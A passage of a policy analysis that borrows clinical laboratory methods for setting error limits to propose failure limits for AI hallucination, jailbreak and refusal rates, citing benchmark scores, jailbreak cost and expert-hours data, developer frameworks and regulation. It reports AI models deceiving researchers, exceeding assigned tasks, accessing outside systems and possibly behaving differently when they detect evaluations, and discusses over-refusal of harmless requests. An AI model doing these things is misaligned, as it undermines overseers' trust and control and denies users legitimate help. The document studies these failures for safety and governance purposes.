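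The minimum also does not apply to the errors that have caused the most trouble. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that usually appear more than once in the training text, such as references to books and articles. The same should hold for well-known court cases, though not for obscure ones. When a hospital tool summarises a letter, the letter contains the facts, so their rarity in the training text does not justify adding an allergy that the letter does not mention.

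Jailbreaks and missing refusals have no natural minimum rate either, since a model could avoid both by refusing everything. The lowest achievable rate depends on how many legitimate requests the model must answer, just as the lowest hallucination rate depends on how often it may abstain. A buyer therefore has to decide how useful the model must be before anyone can find out how low its failure rate can go.

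## Limits based on the best performance achieved

Nobody can work out from theory how low a useful AI model's failure rate can go, but the rates of existing models give some idea. If one chatbot answers ordinary questions well and complies with 1% of jailbreak attempts, a regulator can fairly ask why another complies with 10%. Medical laboratories reason this way under Model 3 of the Milan scheme, which bases limits on the best achievable performance. This requires a fair comparison of what different laboratories or methods achieve, but no estimate of harm or natural variation.

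### The best method or most laboratories

When nobody has derived a convincing limit from patient outcomes, a laboratory can at least limit error to what the best available method achieves. It might do this for C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver releases during inflammation. CRP fluctuates by roughly a third around its set point in healthy people, so the half rule from Model 2 would allow an imprecision of about 17%, but routine analysers achieve a few per cent. CRP can also rise a hundredfold within days during a serious infection, and its fluctuation in healthy people is a poor guide to how precisely a doctor needs to track that rise.

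A laboratory can also aim for the level that most of its peers reach. Suppose 100 laboratories take part in an external quality assessment scheme. Under the 80% rule that Jones and colleagues mention, the limit is the 80th-smallest error. If that error is 4%, laboratories with larger errors fail. Nearly all the laboratories would fail if the organiser instead set the limit at the best laboratory's error, say 1%.

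The 80% rule therefore suits a regulator, while the best laboratory's result is more useful to a manufacturer designing the next analyser, because it shows that a 1% error is possible.

### Goals and specifications

At a conference in Prague in October 2023, laboratory specialists discussed what to call a limit that no current method can meet. *When bias becomes part of imprecision* reports their conclusion that "specification" should mean a requirement that methods can meet now, and that one they cannot meet is better called a goal. Manufacturers can use goals to plan products, while laboratories need specifications that they must meet. One test may need both, derived from different models. For sodium, the limit from biological variation would become a goal, since most routine tests miss it, and the specification would be the level that most laboratories reach.

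The distinction between a goal and a specification is also useful for AI. Suppose a harm calculation shows that at most 0.1% of attackers should get past a model's safeguards, but 2% get past those of the best model on sale. If a regulator made 0.1% a specification, every model would be illegal or, more likely, everyone would ignore the limit. The regulator could instead make 0.1% a goal, so that developers can see how much they still have to improve, and set a specification of 2% or 3% to remove the worst products in the meantime.

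Borrowing these terms for AI safety carries a risk. Laboratories are right to keep using a sodium test that misses its goal, because the test still helps patients. But a model that misses a goal for catastrophic misuse may do more harm than good, and the lack of a better rival is not a reason to release it.

### Break rates in independent tests

The nearest thing to an external quality assessment scheme for jailbreaks is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs new models on tests that it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. It has tested 54 models on jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. For three models that it reported on in November 2026, the chance that a single attempt broke the safeguards was:

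| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models whose names it hides from them. In a challenge that ran from 16 to 27 November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Overall, 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke at least one model.

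Other sources give very different numbers. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. The difference between this July result and the November figures does not show that safeguards became many times better, because Cisco tested different models with different requests and counted results per conversation.

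Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The test itself can account for part of such a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, explains that the company generated its fixed set of jailbreaks by attacking earlier models, which naturally do badly on prompts designed to defeat them. OpenAI also switches off its other safeguards for these tests, so the results describe the model alone, and a buyer cannot compare them with a rival's results for a complete product.

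Converting results to the same unit doesn't make them comparable, because the choice of attacks evidently matters as much as the unit. In OpenAI's internal tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If attempts were independent, about 3.1% of attackers would succeed within 15 tries (1 − 0.9979^15). On Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks of this kind, the estimated success rate within 15 tries was 8.5%, even though that version of the model had its safeguards on.

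*Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends reporting results both with and without safeguards, which would help. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has developed a common benchmark that measures a model's safety first on ordinary test prompts and then under known jailbreaks, and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". Setting a limit on the gap alone would be a mistake, because a model whose failure rate rises from 1% to 6% under attack is much safer than one whose rate rises from 20% to 24%, even though its gap is larger.

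### Refusal scores

For dangerous-capability refusal, several developers' models have taken the same test. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology questions, of which 398 are hazardous enough that a model should refuse them for general users and 144 are harmless. Recent results show how differently developers have struck the balance:

| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
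|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), and those for Beam from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's refusal score was the second best of the 13 models compared, although it failed to refuse more than a third of the hazardous questions. Some of those questions concern research that verified scientists may legitimately do, so not every failure to refuse helps someone build a weapon. But a developer that advertised "second best in the industry" would give buyers a much better impression than the score justifies.

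Combining the best figure from each column would require a model to refuse 99% of hazardous questions and answer about 98% of harmless ones. None of the three models does both, so this combination is a goal rather than a specification. The two figures in a specification have to come from the same model, which means deciding whether Claude's balance or Grok's better suits the product.

These scores also change after release. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of harmless questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while its refusals of hazardous questions barely changed. A few days later, Anthropic wrote in its document for Claude Fable 5.2 that it had continued to reduce its safety classifiers' false positives. Grok 4.7's refusal rate for hazardous questions fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. SecureBio attributes the changes in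 both Opus 5.5's and Grok 4.7's scores to blocks applied outside the model itself. A regulator who derived a limit from launch scores would therefore be basing it on products that have since changed.

### Hallucination scores

Hallucination results are the least comparable, because developers choose questions to suit their own purposes. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users of its earlier models reported a factual error. It checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are expected to be much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

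A test like this is good for checking whether a known weakness persists, but it can make a new model look more reliable than the old one when it isn't. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of all questions wrong, independently of each other, and each repeats its own mistakes whenever it is retested. On a test made up of the old model's mistakes, the old model gets 100% of the questions wrong and the new one gets 10% wrong, although they are equally reliable.

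Abstentions also complicate Anthropic's figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an error rate of 12.1% on a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the lowest of the models compared. The model answered "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions. If it gave an answer to all the others, 27% of those answers were wrong (12.1 / 44.8). On a test of questions with false premises, the model responded honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made this test harder, so these figures are not comparable with those in its earlier reports.

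A hospital that wants a best-achievable limit for letter summaries would do better to organise its own small scheme. It could give the same 500 letters to every available tool and have the same doctors check all the summaries. Laboratories' schemes work because one organiser sends out the samples and judges the results, and a hospital can do both.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The July 2026 results were:

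| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI calls these figures optimistic because they assume the attacker makes little effort. For some models, attackers with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

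Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a leading model ought to withstand. It built the standard entirely from defences that developers already use. This is a specification in the Prague sense, because developers have shown that they can meet its requirements.

The ranking is less helpful for choosing a number. Any threshold from $300 to $14,000 would pass the same two models and fail the other two, so we cannot tell from the data whether $1,000 or $10,000 is the better limit. A limit in dollars also needs a date, because the cost of a jailbreak changes with the price of computing. If that price halves, a jailbreak that cost $14,000 costs $7,000 on the same model. The lower figure is correct, because the attack has become cheaper. A high jailbreak cost also does not show that a model is useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5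 is resistant partly because it blocks requests that are probably harmless.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how long its specialists need to jailbreak a model. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two models released six months apart. The institute's team jailbroke the older one in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours. The team had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

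The time needed for a universal jailbreak varied with the subject and the company. On one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, while one for other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies credits the progress to companies' investment in particular safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Models with public weights had improved much less.

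Jailbreak limits are better expressed as the hours an attack takes than as a percentage, because safeguards protect people by delaying an attack until the attacker gives up, as in the calculation by Clymer and colleagues.

But Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric", and a single result can mislead. If the average time to a jailbreak is seven hours and success is equally likely in every hour of trying, about 13% of teams would succeed within the first hour and about 13% would still be trying after 14 hours. A developer could therefore get a very good or very bad score by luck. The result also depends on who is trying and what they already know. A team that spends seven hours on one model may need only 20 minutes for the next if it has the same weakness.

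A more useful specification would set a time and limit the share of teams that succeed within it, for example "no more than half of expert teams find a universal jailbreak for biological requests within four hours". In the same example, about 44% of teams would succeed in that time, so the model would meet this limit. It would not meet a limit of one team in ten within 40 hours, since nearly every team would succeed by then, so that limit would be a goal. Either specification needs to include the teams' skill, their tools and the attacks that were public at the time.

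Limits for jailbreaks are better based on hours of red-teaming, provided that several teams take part. For plainly worded dangerous requests, the percentage of failures is still a better basis, because nobody is trying to get round the refusal. Red-teaming hours don't apply to hallucinations that the user did not try to cause.

### From published scores to a limit

A percentile turns a list of scores into a limit. Suppose ten models have break rates of 0.3%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.6%, 2.1%, 2.9%, 3.8%, 5.0%, 7.5% and 11.4%. The ends of this range are those of Gray Swan's November challenge, and the eight figures between them are invented. The regulator then has to choose how many models should pass:

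| Basis | Limit | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The best model | 0.3% | 1 |
| The best 20% | 0.8% | 2 |
| The best half | 2.1% | 5 |
| The best 80% | 5.0% | 8 |

Reasonable limits are 5.0% for the minimum specification and 0.8% for the desirable one. A model at 3.8% could go on sale, but its developer would know that two competitors make less than a quarter as many errors.

Basing a limit on the single best score is unwise, because that score usually reflects luck as well as ability. If ten models all had a true break rate of 2% and an evaluator made 500 attempts on each, the best of them would typically score about 1%. A limit of 1% would be half the true rate of all ten models. Larger tests reduce this error, and a limit based on a lower-ranked score is less sensitive to one lucky result.

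The limit also depends on which models are on the list. If three weak models with rates of 15%, 20% and 25% are added to the other ten, at least 11 of the 13 must pass to satisfy the 80% rule, and the minimum rises from 5.0% to 15% even though no model has become more dangerous. The regulator therefore needs a rule for which models count, such as one current model from each developer whose products exceed a stated level of capability.

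### Where comparison breaks down

The most serious problem is that the best model may still be unsafe. Even a break rate of 0.3% per attempt gives little protection against someone who keeps trying, and the UK institute's record suggests that a determined expert eventually gets past the safeguards. This objection is weaker for letter summaries, since a hospital can compare the best tool with what its doctors do without one. It is close to decisive for biological weapons, because a ranking does not show how much harm each failure does.

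Only a few companies make the most capable models, so one company's departure could change the 80th percentile substantially. An external quality scheme can have hundreds of member laboratories, and losing one hardly changes the percentile. AI companies also hire from one another and copy one another's safeguards, so they may neglect the same weakness. Five companies that did so would have similar failure rates, even though any of them could have lowered its own.

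Developers can also influence the comparison. They choose which tests to publish, and they replace tests when scores approach 100%, as OpenAI did with two of its older tests of hidden instructions. Replacement is often justified, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them, but it interrupts the record of results that could be used to set a limit. Results can also change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the tests wrongly.

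Even an independent test may not measure everyday behaviour. A laboratory that recognises a scheme's sample can have its best technician run it on its best analyser. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model refuses more often when it detects an evaluation, its measured failure rate and any limit based on it will be too low for ordinary use.

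Finally, a limit that follows current performance gives most companies little reason to improve. In the ten-model example, the developer of the eighth model could let its break rate rise from 5.0% to 7.4% and still pass, because the limit would rise with it. If every developer stopped spending on safeguards, the same eight models would keep passing.

### What comparison is good for

Despite these faults, basing limits on the best performance achieved has a major practical advantage because the data already exist. Nobody knows how many capable attackers there are, but Gray Swan has break rates for 54 models. A regulator could use those rates to set a provisional limit this month and explain exactly how it was derived.

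Comparison with earlier models also exposes failures that a company might otherwise overlook or excuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade the checks that sellers of synthetic DNA carry out. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier models had refused all of them, so the problem was clear without an estimate of harm. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused 100%. Versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so testing only the complete product would not have revealed the problem.

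The regulator can partly remove the incentive not to improve by calculating next year's limit from this year's scores and never letting the limit rise. If 80% of models now achieve a failure rate of 5.0% or lower, next year's limit is 5.0%, and a company whose rate rises to 7.4% fails. If 80% achieve 3.5% or lower next year, the limit for the following year falls to 3.5%.

Such a limit can still become unfair to developers, because attacks improve as well as defences. A model that fails on 3.5% of this year's attacks might fail on 7% of next year's without any change in its safeguards. Retesting a few old models on each new set of attacks would show how much harder the set has become, and the regulator could adjust the limit accordingly. This would be fair to developers, but it wouldn't protect the public from the harder attacks. For a behaviour that could cause mass harm, it is better to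 keep the limit unchanged and expect developers to improve their safeguards.

### The railway rule of "at least as good"

The railway standard EN 50126 also describes a French rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). It requires the overall risk of a new transport system to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. Unlike the rule based on children's death rates, it does not need a figure for tolerable risk. It assumes that passengers and the authorities accept the risk of the existing system.

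The words "taken as a whole" let a designer trade one danger for another. Suppose a hospital's present AI tool harms 10 patients per million answers through hallucinations and 2 through needless abstentions. A new tool that harms 6 and 4 would pass, because the total falls from 12 to 10. It would fail under separate limits for each behaviour. The hospital can only make this trade if it has estimated the harm from both kinds of error, which is some of the work needed for the outcome-based route.

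The railway rule requires comparing risks, and a failure rate can fall while risk rises. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the share of requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of about 4.8. But Astra is also much more capable at hacking. If each failure by Astra is more than 4.8 times as likely to lead to a successful attack as one by Sol, or does more than 4.8 times the damage, Astra is the more dangerous model. A developer applying the rule would therefore have to tighten the failure limit each time capability grew.

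The existing system also has to be a suitable reference. Railways have decades of accident records, and a new train usually replaces one that the public has lived with for years. An AI model that has been on sale for six months has no such record, and perhaps nobody has decided that its risk was acceptable.

Comparing each model only with the previous one is not enough either, because small losses add up. Laboratories have the same problem with reagents, which they buy in batches. *When bias becomes part of imprecision* points out that many laboratories check a new batch only against the current one, and that over several batches the results can drift much further than the permitted bias. It recommends comparing each new batch with the average of all earlier batches. An average of earlier models would be too lenient where safeguards have improved, so an AI developer should keep the best earlier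 model as a fixed reference and retest it alongside each new model on the latest attacks.

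## Choosing a route and fixing the number

The three routes often give different limits for the same test, as with C-reactive protein and sodium. Laboratory specialists have proposed either assigning each measurand to one route by fixed criteria, or working out a limit by every route and using each result to restrict the others.

### Assigning each measurand to one route

Ceriotti, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues, in *Criteria for assigning laboratory measurands to models for analytical performance specifications*, base the assignment on two questions:

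1. Does the measurand have a central role in managing a particular disease, with agreed thresholds at which doctors act? If so, the outcome-based route applies.
2. If not, is the measurand in a steady state in the body? If so, the variation-based route applies.

Platelet counts belong to the outcome-based route. Platelets are the blood cells that stop bleeding, and doctors give a transfusion to a stable patient whose count falls below 10 billion per litre, so an analyser that reads too high could deprive someone of treatment. Calcium in blood plasma goes to the variation-based route because hormones keep it steady. The best-achievable route takes every measurement that fits neither of these, such as calcium in urine.

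The choice of route can depend on what a test is used for. Haemoglobin falls under the outcome-based route when doctors diagnose anaemia or decide on a transfusion, but the variation-based route can apply when they follow one patient over time.

The route assigned to a test determines which evidence to look for, but that evidence may not exist. Ceriotti and colleagues assign thyrotropin, the hormone that controls the thyroid gland, to the outcome-based route because guidelines give several thresholds for it. Yet they know of no clinical trial on how the quality of the test affects the use of those thresholds. In such cases they would use the best-achievable route until somebody does the research.

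They also want every route to offer minimum, desirable and optimum levels, which previously only the biological variation route did. Laboratories could start with the minimum while manufacturers work towards the desirable level. For troponin, the heart-attack marker, they cite figures showing that if the test has no bias, an imprecision below 10% keeps misclassification under 1% of patients, and an imprecision below 6% reduces that to 0.5%. A laboratory could adopt 10% as its minimum level and 6% as its desirable one.

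### Letting the routes restrict one another

Jones and colleagues think it may be wrong to use any route in isolation, even when one of them clearly fits best. They suggest a table that lists what all three routes give for a measurand, together with its uses and the aim of the limit. The laboratory gives most weight to the route with the best and most relevant evidence, then checks the result against two boundary conditions:

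- imprecision need not be lower than the variation-based route requires;
- a limit for routine use has to be achievable with current methods.

The first condition would rule out some outcome-based limits. Ceriotti and colleagues assign triglycerides to the outcome-based route, but a limit stricter than current analysers achieve would fail this condition, because most of the variation in results comes from the patient.

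Treatment for high blood sodium illustrates the second condition. Lowering sodium too fast can make the brain swell, so one protocol advises against a fall of more than 0.5 mmol/L per hour and recommends a test every six hours. At a level of 160 mmol/L, a CV of 0.5% is a standard deviation of 0.8 mmol/L, so the difference between two results has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.8, or about 1.1 mmol/L. At the protocol's maximum rate, sodium falls by 3 mmol/L in six hours, which is large enough to distinguish from this variation, but by only 0.5 mmol/L in one hour, which is too small. Even if research showed that hourly testing saved lives, current analysers could not detect the hourly change, so the precision needed would be a goal and not a specification.

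Surveys of doctors can also produce limits that no laboratory can meet. Jones and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians often treated a change in HbA1c as important when it was no larger than the test's random variation.

The two procedures work well in sequence. The criteria of Ceriotti and colleagues are a quick way to choose a leading route, and the comparison Jones and colleagues recommend can then reveal an error in that route's result.

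### One limit for several uses

When doctors use one test for several purposes, Jones and colleagues propose applying the strictest limit unless the laboratory can clearly separate the uses. Laboratories can do this for cortisol, a stress hormone. A quick, rough cortisol test improves diagnosis when doctors take blood from the veins of the adrenal glands, but it is too crude for diagnosing an excess of cortisol. The quick test can have its own loose limit as long as nobody uses it to diagnose cortisol excess.

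A developer can set different limits for different uses of an AI model if it knows who the users are. For example, it could give verified biologists a version with a looser limit on how often the model fails to refuse when it should, and apply the strict limit to everyone else. If a public chatbot's users aren't verified, the developer has to apply the same limit to the novelist and the worried parent.

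Jones and colleagues also point out that a test result may be used in other calculations, so its errors can spread to them. The same could happen if a hospital fed AI summaries into software that checks for drug interactions. No doctor would see the summary first, so close to 100% of errors would go unnoticed. The hallucination limit would therefore have to be tighter than for summaries that doctors read.

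### The three behaviours side by side

For hallucination in a hospital's letter summaries, the answer to Ceriotti and colleagues' first question is yes, because doctors act on the summaries and the hospital can decide how much harm to accept. The outcome-based route should therefore take priority.

For hallucination in a public chatbot, the criteria lead to a poor choice of route. No single decision depends on the chatbot, but its hallucination rate may be fairly steady, so the second question would select the variation-based route. That route can't limit the failures, because a model's inconsistency is part of the fault rather than natural background variation. The best-achievable route is better until someone can separate the chatbot's uses.

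Jailbreaks matter a great deal to the decision to release a model, but nobody has agreed on a threshold or measured the harm, and attackers prevent a steady state, so only the best-achievable route is left. The same route applies to failures to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, because the harm from each one is just as uncertain.

The table below follows the advice of Jones and colleagues to set out all three routes:

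| Behaviour | Route | What it yields | Quality of evidence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in a named use | Outcome-based | A limit on clinically important errors | Fair for errors that users miss, weak for the harm that follows | Leads |
| | Variation-based | Limits on test noise and on drift between versions, and a comparison with human error | Weak, because human baselines are scarce | Check |
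| | Best-achievable | The rate that the best tools reach on the same documents | Good if the buyer runs the comparison, poor from published scores | Shows whether the limit is attainable |
| Jailbreaks | Outcome-based | Bypass limits that differ by a factor of 100 | Weak | Warns when even the best safeguards may be inadequate |
| | Variation-based | No limit on failures | None | Not used |
| | Best-achievable | Hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak | Fair, but from few teams | Leads for now |
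| Missing refusals | Outcome-based | A break-even ratio between missing refusals and over-refusals | Weak for both kinds of harm | Helps to choose a balance |
| | Variation-based | A limit on test noise only | Fair | Check on the evaluation |
| | Best-achievable | A pair of rates that one model achieves | Good, though scores change after release | Leads for now |

The boundary condition that a limit must be achievable is reasonable for a blood test that helps patients even when it is imperfect. It could do harm if applied to catastrophic AI misuse, because a regulator might keep loosening the limit until some model passed. If even the best safeguards fall far short of the outcome-based range, the regulator should first ask whether anyone should sell such a model to the public.

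The other condition roughly corresponds to the errors already in the documents. If 3% of incoming letters misstate a patient's medicines, cutting the AI tool's error rate from 0.2% to 0.02% would reduce the total from about 3.2% to 3.0%. The hospital would probably help its patients more by improving the letters. This is a reason not to set a tighter limit than the harm calculation requires, but it doesn't justify a looser one.

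### A complete specification for letter summaries

The specification below is for an imaginary hospital whose doctors read AI summaries of incoming letters. It uses the harm chain and invented figures from the earlier letter-summary example, which gave a limit of 0.5%.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Summaries of incoming letters for the hospital's doctors, who can open the original letter |
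| Excluded use | Passing summaries to other software before a doctor has checked them |
| Failure | A summary with at least one statement about a diagnosis, allergy, medicine or dose that the letter does not support |
| Property | Failures as a share of all summaries |
| Aim | Deciding whether to buy a tool and whether to accept an update |
| Minimum level | No more than 0.5% |
| Desirable level | No more than 0.2% |
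| Companion limit | Omissions of the same kinds of fact are no more common than in summaries by the hospital's own staff |
| Rationale | Outcome-based: at most one harmed patient per 100,000 summaries |
| Source | A trial with planted errors for the share that doctors miss, an expert panel for actions and harm, and the hospital's board and patient representatives for the accepted harm |
| Quality of evidence | Moderate for missed errors, low for actions and harm |
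| Review | After a year, or sooner if the model, the screen or the users change |

The minimum level is safe only while doctors keep catching 60% of the errors. The desirable level is calculated as if they catch none, so a tool at 0.2% would stay within the accepted harm even if doctors stopped checking.

The companion limit prevents a tool from passing just because it leaves things out. A summary that mentions no medicines can't contain an invented one, but it could still lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous combination.

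The limit might be wrong because the evidence on actions and harm has a low grade. If 10% instead of 5% of actions harmed the patient, the two levels would fall to 0.25% and 0.1%. The hospital should therefore investigate any harm that occurs and revise the estimate.

Before adopting these figures, the hospital has to find out whether any tool can meet them. Published results suggest that 0.5% may be demanding. The best model in the Finnish study made clinically significant errors in 2.9% of its answers, though it was an older model doing a different task. If the hospital tested several tools on its own letters and the best scored 0.8%, it could sensibly either wait for a better tool or make the errors easier to catch. If a better screen layout halved the share of missed errors, and another planted-error trial confirmed this, the minimum level would rise to 1% and the tool would pass. Raising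 the limit to 1% without changing anything else would mean accepting twice as much harm as the 0.5% limit allows.

The last check is to compare the tool with the hospital's own staff. If doctors who read the full letters misstate one of these facts in only 0.1% of cases, a tool that does so in 0.5% would introduce more errors than it replaced. The hospital could still choose the tool to save time, but it should record that reason in the specification.

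### What developers commit to

No leading AI developer seems to have published anything this specific. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from high-risk industries. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the other nine scored below 10%.

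Some companies put a number on the size of the harm. xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, while OpenAI wrote of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of them also gave a probability of such harm that they would accept.

Stelling and colleagues also looked for measurable limits on safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and found none. Anthropic's standard for one class of models was that people with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model that one attacker in 50 can jailbreak meets that standard. The ratings cover only what companies wrote down, so some companies may have stricter limits in private.

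Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, instead of failure limits. In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight no more than once per billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Capability thresholds leave out the likelihood of harm and often omit outside factors such as the number of attackers and their resources.

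A capability threshold also differs from a failure limit because it determines when a model needs strong safeguards, not how often those safeguards may fail. Two models could cross the same threshold and get the same label even though one lets through 0.1% of attackers and the other 10%.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, comes closer to a complete risk policy. OpenAI wrote it to meet Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and still describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

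OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI also adds a safety margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests can't rule that out.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of these risks, and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the framework gives no acceptable probability and no failure rate for safeguards. Whether a model has reached a threshold is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The safety margin is useful, but it applies to the estimate of what a model can do and doesn't limit how often the model may do it for the wrong person.

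### What governments ask for

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Each signatory agrees to explain and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories normally decide this by defining measurable tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and must include a safety margin. The code sets no acceptable probability, so two companies could sign it and accept very different risks.

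California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines may discourage precise limits, because the state could more easily prove a violation by a company that promised a jailbreak rate below 1% than by one that promised "acceptable" risk.

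The American federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

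Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has until 31 December to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

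These standards could be the first numerical limits that leading developers adopt together, but the commitments do not require numbers. If a company adopted the rule "we test every model for jailbreaks before release", an auditor could confirm only that the tests took place. The auditor could check the result if the rule were "no more than half of expert teams find a universal jailbreak within four hours". In either case the company writes its own standard, so full compliance does not show that the standard is strict enough.

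### The model that did not meet the bar

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, shows that an internal standard can stop a commercial release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. These faults are more serious because the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

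OpenAI appears not to have published a number for the model's score or for the bar the model missed. It may have kept a numerical limit private, or its staff may have weighed several results and decided that they looked bad.

Its other publications fit the second possibility better, though they don't settle it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated the same day as the announcement, calls safety cases an aspiration and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from early December, describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. A company that relied on one pass mark would have less need for this mixture.

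A month earlier, OpenAI had also acted without a published failure rate. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. An unreleased model had also accessed outside systems during internal tests. The company paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

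So a standard can work without a public number if the people applying it are willing to say no, but outsiders can't check whether it is applied consistently. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody outside the company can tell from the September announcement whether that model met the same standard or a lower one.

### Whether a number helps

Stelling and colleagues want companies to state explicit tolerances for two reasons. First, if a company states no tolerance, its choice of safeguards still implies that it accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can't examine that level. Second, a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. They found several frameworks that had become weaker without a clear justification. If a limit rises from 1% to 3% in a year, critics can point to the numbers instead of arguing over whether "appropriate" has changed its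 meaning.

Those who think the science is not ready can point out that the aviation figure rests on decades of flight records, separate tests of parts, and aircraft designs that stay in service for years. AI models change every few months, and attackers adapt to them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about AI risks. Since estimates of harm from misuse differ by a factor of 100, a company could choose inputs that produce a limit it already meets, and the calculation would make that limit look better supported than it is.

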